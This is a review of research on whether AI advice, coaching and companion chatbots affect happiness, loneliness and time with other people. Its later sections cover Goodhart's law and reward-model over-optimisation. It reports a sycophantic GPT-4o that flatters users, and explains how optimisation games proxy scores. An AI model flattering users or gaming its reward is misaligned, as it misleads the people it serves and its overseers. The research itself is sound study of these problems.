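Within those limits, the result is fairly precise. The 95% interval for the difference in the trial's combined wellbeing score at follow-up ran from −0.07 to 0.04, so any advantage of personal advice over a hobby chat was probably very small. The advice groups' slight dip of 0.09 straight after the conversation may have come from spending 20 minutes thinking about a problem.

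By the follow-up, between 6% and 8% of the people in each group had gone from below to above the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or had got noticeably worse. Without the hobby group as a control, it would have been easy to blame the advice. But the conversations were safer than ordinary ones, because a second model screened GPT-4o's replies and replaced any it classed as harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

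People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice that the researchers' grading model classed as high-stakes, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe followed the advice they got. If an assistant told the accountant to resign, she might not check that advice any more carefully than a tip about sleep.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a model personal details about the user raised later wellbeing by only 0.05 on the same score. The Google DeepMind team had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had summaries of the earlier conversations, another's had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long questionnaire, and a third group's had neither.

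Most outcomes were the same with and without personalisation. In all three groups, people came to see the chatbot as more useful and competent and felt closer to it. Personalisation did not change their confidence in their own abilities, which is close to what self-determination theory calls competence. After the first day, people with a personalised model were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations.

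The model having too much personal information cannot fully explain that early reluctance, because on the first day the model with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on. Only its instructions to personalise set it apart, so how a chatbot uses personal details may matter as much as the details themselves. The study mostly measured attitudes to the chatbot and to advice, so it does not show whether a personalised assistant would make the accountant happier.

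In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts who give advice at work, including teachers, counsellors and coaches, preferred language models' advice to Reddit users'. Between them, they compared two replies from Reddit users and two from models for each of 50 posts from a self-discipline forum, without knowing which were which. The models' lead widened when the experts considered long-term benefit. The experts also rated GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

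The judges' approval is consistent with the UK trial's result if the model gives sensible advice but such advice usually changes little. For example, telling the accountant to talk to her manager may change little because she has probably heard that advice already.

### Goals

Coaching goes beyond one-off advice because the coach helps a person choose goals and then asks about progress. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) tested Leon, a career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The study randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the UK and US to one of three ways of setting goals for the coming month. One group talked to Leon for about 22 minutes, another answered written questions on the same topics, and the third only typed in their goals.

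Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Method | Average progress | Difference from no support |
|---|---|---|
| Leon | 3.45 | 0.33 SD |
| Written questions | 3.34 | 0.24 SD, possibly due to chance |
| No support | 3.02 | |

Leon worked better than no support, but not clearly better than the written questions. Those two groups differed by 0.08 SD, and with about 110 people in each, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.4 SD or more, so Leon may still have a modest advantage. The written questions may also look more effective than they are. They took at least 20 minutes, and 53 people in that group gave up during the first session, so those who stayed may have been more determined than average.

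The trial also tested an idea from self-determination theory, that people try harder and for longer when a goal is their own. Researchers call this self-concordance. Participants rated four possible reasons for each goal from 1 to 5, and the score is

self-concordance = (enjoyment + personal importance) − (guilt + outside pressure)

If the accountant wants a partnership mainly because her parents expect it, she might rate enjoyment 2, importance 3, guilt 4 and pressure 5, which gives −4. She might rate training for charity work 4, 5, 2 and 1, which gives +6. The theory predicts she will put more lasting effort into the charity goal.

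Leon did not raise self-concordance, perhaps because everyone in the trial had chosen their own goals. It did make people feel more accountable than the written questions did, by 0.43 SD, and people who felt more accountable made more progress. But the trial did not randomize how accountable people felt, so more motivated people may have reported both more accountability and more progress.

If Leon works by making people feel accountable, self-determination theory suggests that its effect would fade when the check-ins stop, because feeling answerable to a chatbot is closer to outside pressure than to autonomy. The two-week trial was too short to test this. It also did not measure happiness, and Leon's users were no more enthusiastic about their goals than people in the other groups.

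*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots in an experiment with 543 people. People wrote more specific goals and better if-then plans, such as "If it is Monday at eight, I will send one application," when a chatbot combined step-by-step guidance with feedback on their drafts. Offering examples made no difference to the main results. None of the chatbots increased people's commitment to their goals or their intention to act on the plans.

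The longest coaching trial lasted about ten months. Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues (2022), in *Coaching at Scale*, gave students at a British business school access to Vici, a scripted chatbot from before the era of large language models. Vici helped them set goals and asked about their progress at least once a month for six months. The control group wrote down goals and received a fact sheet. Three months after the monthly sessions ended, goal attainment was 0.60 SD higher in the Vici group. The groups did not differ in wellbeing, resilience or stress.

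The 0.60 figure may be too high. The averages in the same paper imply a difference of about 0.5 SD, and those in the team's reanalysis of the trial, *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (2022), imply less than 0.4. Of the 134 students assigned to each group, 75 remained in the Vici group and 94 in the control group. If students who were making little progress with Vici were more likely to leave, the remaining users' results would overstate how well it worked. The measure also multiplied students' ratings of their progress by their ratings of the goal's difficulty, so a student could score higher just by rating the same goal as harder.

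Students who reached more of their goals were hardly any happier; the correlation between goal attainment and wellbeing was only 0.09. An assistant that gets the accountant her partnership may have done what she asked without making her happier, though on a preference theory of wellbeing it has still benefited her. But designers who want to make people happier cannot use progress towards goals as a proxy for happiness.

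The evidence on how AI coaches compare with human ones is contradictory. In their second paper, Terblanche and colleagues compared the Vici results with those of an earlier trial, in which similar students had six monthly sessions with professional coaches. Average goal attainment at the end was almost identical, at 41.1 with Vici and 41.2 with the human coaches. But the trials took place two years apart, and students could keep using Vici during the last three months, whereas the human coaching in the earlier trial had stopped by then.

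de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack (2026), in *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot*, compared the two directly. They assigned 114 senior managers at an education company to a human coach, a chatbot with generative AI or a waiting list. The human coaches produced medium to large improvements in outcomes such as goals and wellbeing, and the chatbot produced none that the researchers could detect. With roughly 38 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a chatbot effect as large as the one Leon had. The managers were also colleagues of the lead researcher, who studies coaching at a business school and had predicted that human coaches would do better. Managers who knew this may have rated their human coaching more generously. Another research group registered a head-to-head trial, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching* (2026), in June 2026.

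### Meaning

The evidence on whether AI can help people find meaning is much thinner. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* cites a 2025 preprint by Schöne and colleagues, whose title states that structured conversations with AI can increase happiness and meaning in life. They measured the effect at only one point in time. People may well feel that life has more purpose just after talking about what matters to them, but that feeling is not worth much if it fades within hours.

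The longer trials measured meaning only as part of broader measures. The flourishing scale in the Flourish trial includes questions about meaning, relationships, engagement and self-acceptance, so the total score could stay the same even if one of these changed.

Leon was a career coach, but 40% of the goals people set with it in the trial had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11% of goals set using the written questions and 13% of those set with no support. The designers had told Leon to follow the user's lead when other things mattered more. The accountant might open the app to plan a promotion and end up with a goal of seeing her sister every week. Leon users who set at least one goal outside work had self-concordance 0.44 SD higher than those who set none. The two groups may have differed from the start, so this does not show that broader goals raised self-concordance.

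A chatbot that asks good questions may help people notice what they value. Researchers would need a much longer trial to establish whether those people then live differently and find more meaning a year later. Self-determination theory suggests that such a chatbot should ask more than it tells, because a purpose that someone takes from a machine is less likely to feel like their own.

### Why some trials found gains and others did not

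The trials differ in what they compared the system with, how long they lasted and what they measured.

| System | Model | Compared with | Last comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Better positive affect, same negative affect |
| Therabot | Generative chatbot built for therapy | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Fewer symptoms |
| UK advice trial | GPT-4o | Hobby chat with GPT-4o | 2–3 weeks | Same wellbeing |
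| Leon | Claude Sonnet | No support | 2 weeks | More goal progress |
| Leon | Claude Sonnet | Written questions | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| Vici | Script, no language model | Fact sheet | About 10 months | More goal attainment, same wellbeing |
| Coach for managers | Chatbot with generative AI | Waiting list | Within 3 months | No clear gain |

Most of the gains appeared when the comparison group got little or no support. The Leon trial gives the best evidence that this matters, because it compared Leon with both no support and written questions. The written questions produced about three quarters of Leon's advantage over no support, although that share is very uncertain. Much of what a coach adds may come from making people think about what they want. Flourish might also look less effective if compared with a paper diary.

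A waiting list is still the right comparison if the accountant would otherwise do nothing about her mood, because she needs to know whether the app is better than nothing. If she already has ChatGPT on her phone, or would be willing to fill in a worksheet, she needs a trial that compares the app with those.

The choice of control group cannot explain all the differences in results, since the managers' chatbot failed to beat even a waiting list. The amount of use probably matters too. Flourish's users opened the app on about 16 days, while people in the UK trial had one conversation. The choice of outcome also matters, since Vici changed people's progress on goals, as it was built to do, but not their wellbeing. Because the trials differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. A trial that gave some people six weeks of Flourish and others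 six weeks of chats about hobbies with the same model would separate the effect of the app's method from that of time spent chatting.

All the models in the table are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models may remember more about a user's life and notice when a suggestion has failed. But the judges in *When AI Gives Advice* preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5, which suggests that better general ability does not guarantee better help. And even good advice may not help the accountant much if her manager keeps bullying her.

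## What AI use does to time with other people

An hour with an AI could have gone to something else. If it replaces an hour with other people, it can leave someone less happy overall even though she enjoys it. Suppose the accountant's affect, from 0 to 10, is 5 when she works alone, 6 when she talks to her assistant and 7 when she has lunch with a colleague (invented figures). Talking to the assistant makes her a point happier if she would otherwise have been alone, and a point less happy if she would have been at lunch. If a share s of her hours with the assistant replaces time with colleagues, the average change per hour is

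(1 − s) × 1 + s × (−1) = 1 − 2s

She is worse off once s is above one half. But she would rate every conversation 6, so an assistant that only asks how she feels afterwards cannot detect the loss.

When AI use replaces time with other people, researchers call it displacement. An accountant who asks her AI assistant, instead of her sister, how to handle her manager is displacing that time directly. Displacement can also be indirect, when a task no longer involves another person. If the assistant checks figures that she used to go through with a colleague, she loses the chat that came with the work, even though she didn't turn to the assistant for company.

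Indirect displacement is harder to notice because the conversations with AI have nothing to do with the user's social life. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. They also cite studies linking even brief exchanges, such as thanking a stranger, to better mood and a stronger sense of belonging. AI could also have the opposite effect by helping people finish work sooner, which would leave them more time for friends.

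### Two weeks without AI

To find out which effect is larger, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment between May and July 2026. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group |
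|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 SD lower |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 SD higher |
| Social support | 0.10 SD higher |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 SD higher, possibly due to chance |
| Emotional state and general wellbeing | No clear difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | 0.16 SD lower |

In short daily surveys, the two-week group also reported seeing more people, and the gap widened as the days passed. They did not clearly work less.

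The effect on loneliness was small. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the two-week group were less lonely than the average person in the other group, compared with 50% if giving up AI had no effect. The data are consistent with a reduction in loneliness of anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations.

Neither emotional state nor general wellbeing clearly changed in the experiment, so it does not show that ChatGPT makes people unhappy. At the follow-up, general wellbeing was 0.07 SD higher in the two-week group, but the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.19.

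When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Another 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, but 42.3% described little or no change. The experiment measured the total effect of giving up AI, so it cannot show how much of that effect came from participants turning to other people for these tasks again.

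Zhao and colleagues' results apply best to people who can give up AI fairly easily. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and accepted only those willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for her job, or for company late at night, might have refused.

Participants also knew how long they had to stop using AI. Anyone who gives it up for two weeks and then answers questions about loneliness can guess what the researchers expect. Making the other group stop for a day reduces this problem but does not remove it. The software could detect messages sent to ChatGPT, but the study relied entirely on participants' own reports of loneliness and contact with people.

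Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because about a fifth of those who finished the two-week condition broke the rules at least once.

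The lower loneliness at the follow-up is hard to interpret. Participants could use AI again by then, but the two-week group said they still used it less. Usage records from participants who shared them showed no clear difference. The experiment may have changed people's habits, or only how they described them.

### Relief from companion chatbots

Chatbots built to keep people company relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; published in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026) measured people's loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after they spent 15 minutes on one of several activities.

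| Activity | Change in loneliness |
|---|---|
| Chatting with a stranger | −7.1 |
| Chatting with an AI companion | −6.8 |
| Watching YouTube | −3.1, possibly due to chance |
| Doing nothing | +4.9 |

The chatbot did about as well as the stranger, but the analysis included only 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a stranger, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

A larger experiment, in which every chatbot ran on GPT-4, tested what made the difference. A companion instructed to be caring and friendly reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, while an assistant instructed to avoid emotional responses reduced it by only 2.1. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, and De Freitas and colleagues consider this the main reason for its advantage.

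In a week-long trial, one group talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day and another only answered questions about loneliness. The companion's users were on average 5.9 points less lonely after a session than before it. But there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. Their loneliness before sessions averaged 36.6 over the week, while the other group scored 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness fell from day to day in both groups, so the AI companion probably did not cause that decline.

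Texting a person every day may reduce loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer in a trial of new college students, summarised in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only texting a human had a significant effect, according to the news site 404 Media. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The meeting, and any lack of memory in the chatbot, could have favoured the human peer. Students paired with a peer also gained a contact at their own college.

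### Months of use

A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI compared different ways of using a chatbot, but had no group that went without one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

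Every condition involved using a chatbot, so comparing them cannot show whether chatbot use itself affects loneliness. The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, the planning formula used earlier gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD, twice the effect on loneliness in the abstention experiment.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for both patterns in more than 2,000 adults followed for a year in four countries. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected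 later used chatbots more, but more chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented companions. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using the platform. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

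On Zhang and colleagues' estimates, reduced contact with people accounts for less than a third of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. Chatbot use that was one SD more intense went with 0.17 SD less time with people, and one SD more time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 0.02 SD through reduced contact. The estimated loss that did not involve contact was larger, at 0.06 SD, although it could be due to chance.

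Chatbots may not cause even that share. The study measured time with people only in the second survey, so it cannot show whether anyone's contact fell. People may turn to Character.AI because they have few chances to see others. Part of the link also comes from the wellbeing score itself, because three of its six questions concern loneliness, belonging and support from others. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific.

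These figures help explain why two weeks without AI might reduce loneliness but leave general wellbeing unchanged. If the link between contact and wellbeing is causal and applies to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rise of 0.18 SD in their in-person contact would improve wellbeing by only 0.18 × 0.15, or about 0.03 SD. A simple trial would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to detect this. AI use could therefore displace time with other people but reduce the average user's happiness very little.

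### When people come to seem like harder work

An assistant can also affect relationships without reducing the time people spend on them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a neutral version of GPT-4o with one instructed to affirm users' views. Sycophancy is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify.

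In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version expected that being understood would take more effort (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). If the accountant's assistant agrees with everything she says about her manager, she may see less reason to call her sister, who might have pointed out that the manager was right about the late report.

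A three-week trial with 1,364 people tested whether such effects build up. People in the AI groups had twelve conversations about personal matters. By the end, those who talked to a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

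The sycophantic version made people feel more understood by the AI, but did not clearly make them feel less understood by others. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points with the neutral version, but by only 0.13 points with the sycophantic version. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people judged their relationships against a more flattering standard. That fits the data, but the trial did not randomise the size of this gap, so it cannot establish that the gap caused the dissatisfaction.

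The conversation topics probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because empty agreement could do the most damage there. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the neutral one, and the researchers found no difference between the versions in emotional wellbeing over the three weeks. A company that checked only its users' mood would therefore have found nothing wrong, and might have preferred the sycophantic version. It could not rely on users to avoid the problem either, because when 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

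### Relief tonight, fewer people next month

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from when they measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it minutes after a conversation, while Zhao and colleagues measured it over two weeks and again a month after the start. The accountant could feel less lonely after each chat and still become lonelier over the year as she stops calling her sister. In the abstention experiment, people who had started using ChatGPT earlier benefited more from stopping, which fits an effect that grows as habits form. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and how many hours a day people used AI made no difference.

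What people would do instead of using AI matters as much as the timing. An AI companion looks good compared with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier, but it looked worse compared with a fellow student who texted every day. Zhao and colleagues compared AI use with whatever people did without it, which for some included asking friends and colleagues. Li's trial is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot or call a friend. The results of De Freitas and colleagues are more relevant to someone who has nobody to call at three in the morning.

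Users also differ in how much human contact they could lose. A chatbot may displace almost nothing for a housebound person who sees one visitor a week, while an office worker who asks it thirty questions a day may lose many small exchanges with colleagues. But people with few social ties may still be at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing. This is a correlation rather than a trial result, and unhappy people may be more likely to seek that support.

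The design of a system probably matters too, since students became less lonely with Flourish, which encourages its users to contact other people.

### Measuring displacement

An assistant designed to make people happier needs information about their lives outside the conversation. A few questions could provide a good deal of it.

| Question | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did you see yesterday, and for how long? | A fall in contact | Says nothing about quality |
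| How satisfied are you with your time with other people? | Relationships that have come to feel worse | People's standards may change |
| Who would you have asked about this without the assistant? | Direct displacement | People may not know |
| How lonely have you felt this week? | A lasting change | Has many causes besides AI |

A fixed schedule matters especially here because a companion's effect is strongest right after a conversation. The assistant needs to ask both of the first two questions, because in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, a system that counted only hours with other people would have found no problem. The answer options also need to cover a wide enough range. The top option in the Character.AI survey was "more than 3 hours per day", so someone whose time with people fell from six hours a day to four would have given the same answer both times.

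More contact is not always better. If the accountant spends less time with her bullying manager, her contact score falls but her life improves. Asking her whom she saw would help identify such cases, but it would also give the company a record of people who never agreed to be included.

Indirect displacement is the hardest kind to detect by asking people, because they rarely notice a conversation that never happened. A company could instead ask for volunteers and pause the assistant for a random half of them. The planning formula gives about 1,570 people per group to detect a difference of 0.10 SD in loneliness, a small number for a product with millions of users.

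Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss the effects on people outside it. When the accountant stops asking a colleague for help, the colleague loses a conversation too. Zhang and colleagues raise the same concern about the partners, friends and relatives of people who use AI companions. A system that surveys only its users gives these people a weight of zero in the weighted sum of everyone's happiness. The effect on them could be good or bad, since some colleagues would be glad of fewer interruptions.

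To measure it, researchers could assign whole offices to use an assistant or go without, and survey everyone who works there, including people who never use it. Colleagues' scores tend to resemble each other, so this takes more people. If m is the number of people in each office and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten people per office and a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1.45, from 1,570 people per group to about 2,280, or 228 offices. Such a trial could also detect a change that individual pauses cannot. If one accountant gives up AI for two weeks, she can still ask her colleagues for help, but they may be less used to giving it if they have been asking an AI for years.

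## What goes wrong when a measure of happiness becomes a target

A questionnaire that describes people's happiness fairly well can stop doing so once a system tries to raise the score. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

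Goodhart's law is only a tendency, despite its name, and it has several causes that do different amounts of damage. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four, which often occur together.

| Cause | What happens | Happiness example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on noise | The highest score is partly luck | An assistant tests 100 suggestions and keeps the one whose testers happened to have a good week |
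| Extreme values | The system goes beyond the range in which the measure worked | Among people who work 35 to 60 hours a week, those with shorter hours are more satisfied, so a system recommends not working at all |
| Broken causal links | The system raises the measure without affecting happiness | Happier users write longer lists of good things in their day, so an app prompts everyone to write longer lists |
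| Deliberate gaming | Someone with other aims changes the measure | A manager whose bonus depends on staff happiness tells staff what to answer |

Facebook once adopted a target that relied on an uncertain causal link. Research had found that people who interacted with friends on social media tended to feel better than people who only scrolled. From late 2017, the company favoured posts that it predicted would lead to "meaningful" interactions, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*. This should have helped if interacting makes people happier, but if happier people simply interact more, Facebook could have increased interactions without making anyone happier. There is no public account of how the change affected users' wellbeing.

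### How much of a high score is luck

Noise does damage even when the measure is unbiased and nobody cheats. Suppose the accountant's assistant can choose among 100 suggestions whose true benefits follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. The assistant has only a measured score for each:

measured score = true benefit + error

The errors are independent of the benefits and also have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. Variances add, so the measured scores have an SD of √(1 + 1), or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 SD above the mean. The winning suggestion therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

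Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. When both averages are zero, it becomes

expected benefit = measured score × variance of benefit ÷ (variance of benefit + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so the expected benefit is half the score, or about 1.8. That is far better than choosing at random, which would give an expected benefit of 0. But an assistant that used the score as its prediction would predict twice the benefit the accountant could expect.

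| Suggestions tested | Winner's measured score | Winner's true benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

If errors in the score follow a bell curve, testing more suggestions and choosing the highest-scoring one makes the score overstate the benefit by a wider margin, but the benefit itself still rises.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the form of Goodhart's law that seems easiest to beat, because a designer can use the formula above to shrink each score. If all the errors have the same variance, shrinking corrects the forecast but leaves the same suggestion ranked first. Shrinking can change the choice when some suggestions have been tested less than others. Suppose one suggestion scores 3 in a small trial with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 in a larger trial with an error variance of 0.5. Their expected benefits are 0.75 and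 1.33, so the assistant should recommend the second, even though its score is lower.

### When one large error decides the choice

Under the bell curve, very large errors are almost impossible. Suppose instead that a software fault adds 10 points to the score of one of the 100 suggestions, chosen at random. The assistant will almost certainly choose that suggestion. Because the fault could have affected any of them, the suggestion's expected benefit is 0, the same as if the assistant had picked one at random.

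Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve, have a similar effect. As the assistant tests more suggestions, the top score increasingly comes from one huge error rather than from a good suggestion with a modest error in its favor. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about systems that demand ever higher scores, assuming that errors are independent of benefits. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the benefits, the expected benefit falls back to the average of all the options. If the errors have a light enough tail and the benefits have no upper limit, the expected benefit keeps rising.

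El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. As a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that if a measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half of the options may be counterproductive. By the same rule, safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, far higher than any happiness questionnaire achieves.

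Nobody has established whether errors in measuring happiness have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also point out that a score with fixed limits prevents the worst result. A learned wellbeing function may have no such limits. A questionnaire scored from 0 to 10 has them, but they are wide enough to allow large errors. If most suggestions change life satisfaction by a tenth of a point, an error of three points is large enough to determine which suggestion the machine chooses.

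Some researchers have looked for training methods that protect against this problem. Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses a different penalty that limits the influence of extreme scores.

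The errors may also be largest where people's lives are worst. Suppose a system ranks care homes by how happy residents say they are. In most homes the answers are roughly right, but in the worst one, residents are afraid to complain and all answer 10 out of 10. The system would then rank that home first. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal in this way, selecting more strongly for high scores can make the true result worse without limit, even if the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

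El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation system. The measure used to choose among them underestimated how much users' tastes would shift towards whatever they had already been shown. Across all versions, the measure correlated at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, yet the version that scored highest on it achieved less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best version did. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that the top-scoring option can be poor even when the measure correlates well with satisfaction overall.

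### What the target leaves out

Even when every measurement is exact, a target can also cause harm if it covers only some of the things people value. Suppose the accountant cares equally about pay, promotion, sleep and friendships, but her assistant tries to raise only pay and promotion. To reflect her limited time and energy, this invented example assumes that the squares of her four scores cannot add up to more than 100.

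| Stage | Pay and promotion (each) | Sleep and friendships (each) | Target | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Lopsided | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Target at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the assistant helps her, because she had neglected her career. After the balanced stage, each gain at work is worth less to her than what she loses elsewhere. The last step adds only 0.1 to the target and takes away what was left of her sleep and friendships. An assistant that tracked only the target would record progress at every stage.

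Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, whose work first appeared in 2020, proved a general version of this. Their own example is a recommendation system whose users and owners value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the wellbeing of the community. Whichever two of these the designers put in the target, overall value eventually falls below where it started. In the general case, it can fall below any chosen level. The proof rests on these assumptions:

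- People value every item, and more of each is always better.
- All the items draw on the same limited resources.
- Pushing any item far enough is either impossible or makes life worse overall, for example because each extra gain is worth less and costs more.
- At least one item missing from the target can become very bad.
- The system keeps pursuing the same target as far as it can.

Some of these assumptions fit happiness better than others. An hour spent working cannot also be spent with friends, but sleep may help the accountant do her job, so the two don't always compete. How much she loses depends on how bad the neglected items can get. In the invented example they cannot fall below zero, so she ends up only about two points below her starting total. Serious illness or complete isolation could leave her much worse off.

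The last assumption better fits a system that acts on its own than one that gives advice. The accountant can refuse the fifth suggestion to work late, so an adviser may never push her far beyond the balanced stage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the loss by updating the target often enough, provided the system does not waste resources or change things too quickly.

Adding items to the target helps only with those items. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes adding a score for six areas of flourishing to the objectives of AI systems, with safeguards so that gains in one area cannot hide losses in another. It cites a benchmark that combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. If the assistant measured all four of the accountant's items, the bottom row of the table would have an ordinary average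 of 3.5 but a geometric mean of 0. The safeguard would not protect her friendships if the designers had not thought to measure them. Ruan and colleagues do not consider their score ready to use as a reward for an AI system.

### Over-optimised reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart's law in AI come from preference training. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, much as other researchers trained wellbeing functions on ranked scenarios. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

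Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured what happens when optimising for a proxy goes too far. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements and then optimised answers for the proxy score. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell.

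In one version, a language model wrote n answers to each prompt and the proxy model picked the best. The gold score then followed

gold score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d is the distance between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, α is how quickly selection raises the gold score at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors offset that gain as d grows. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the same amount of selection did less damage.

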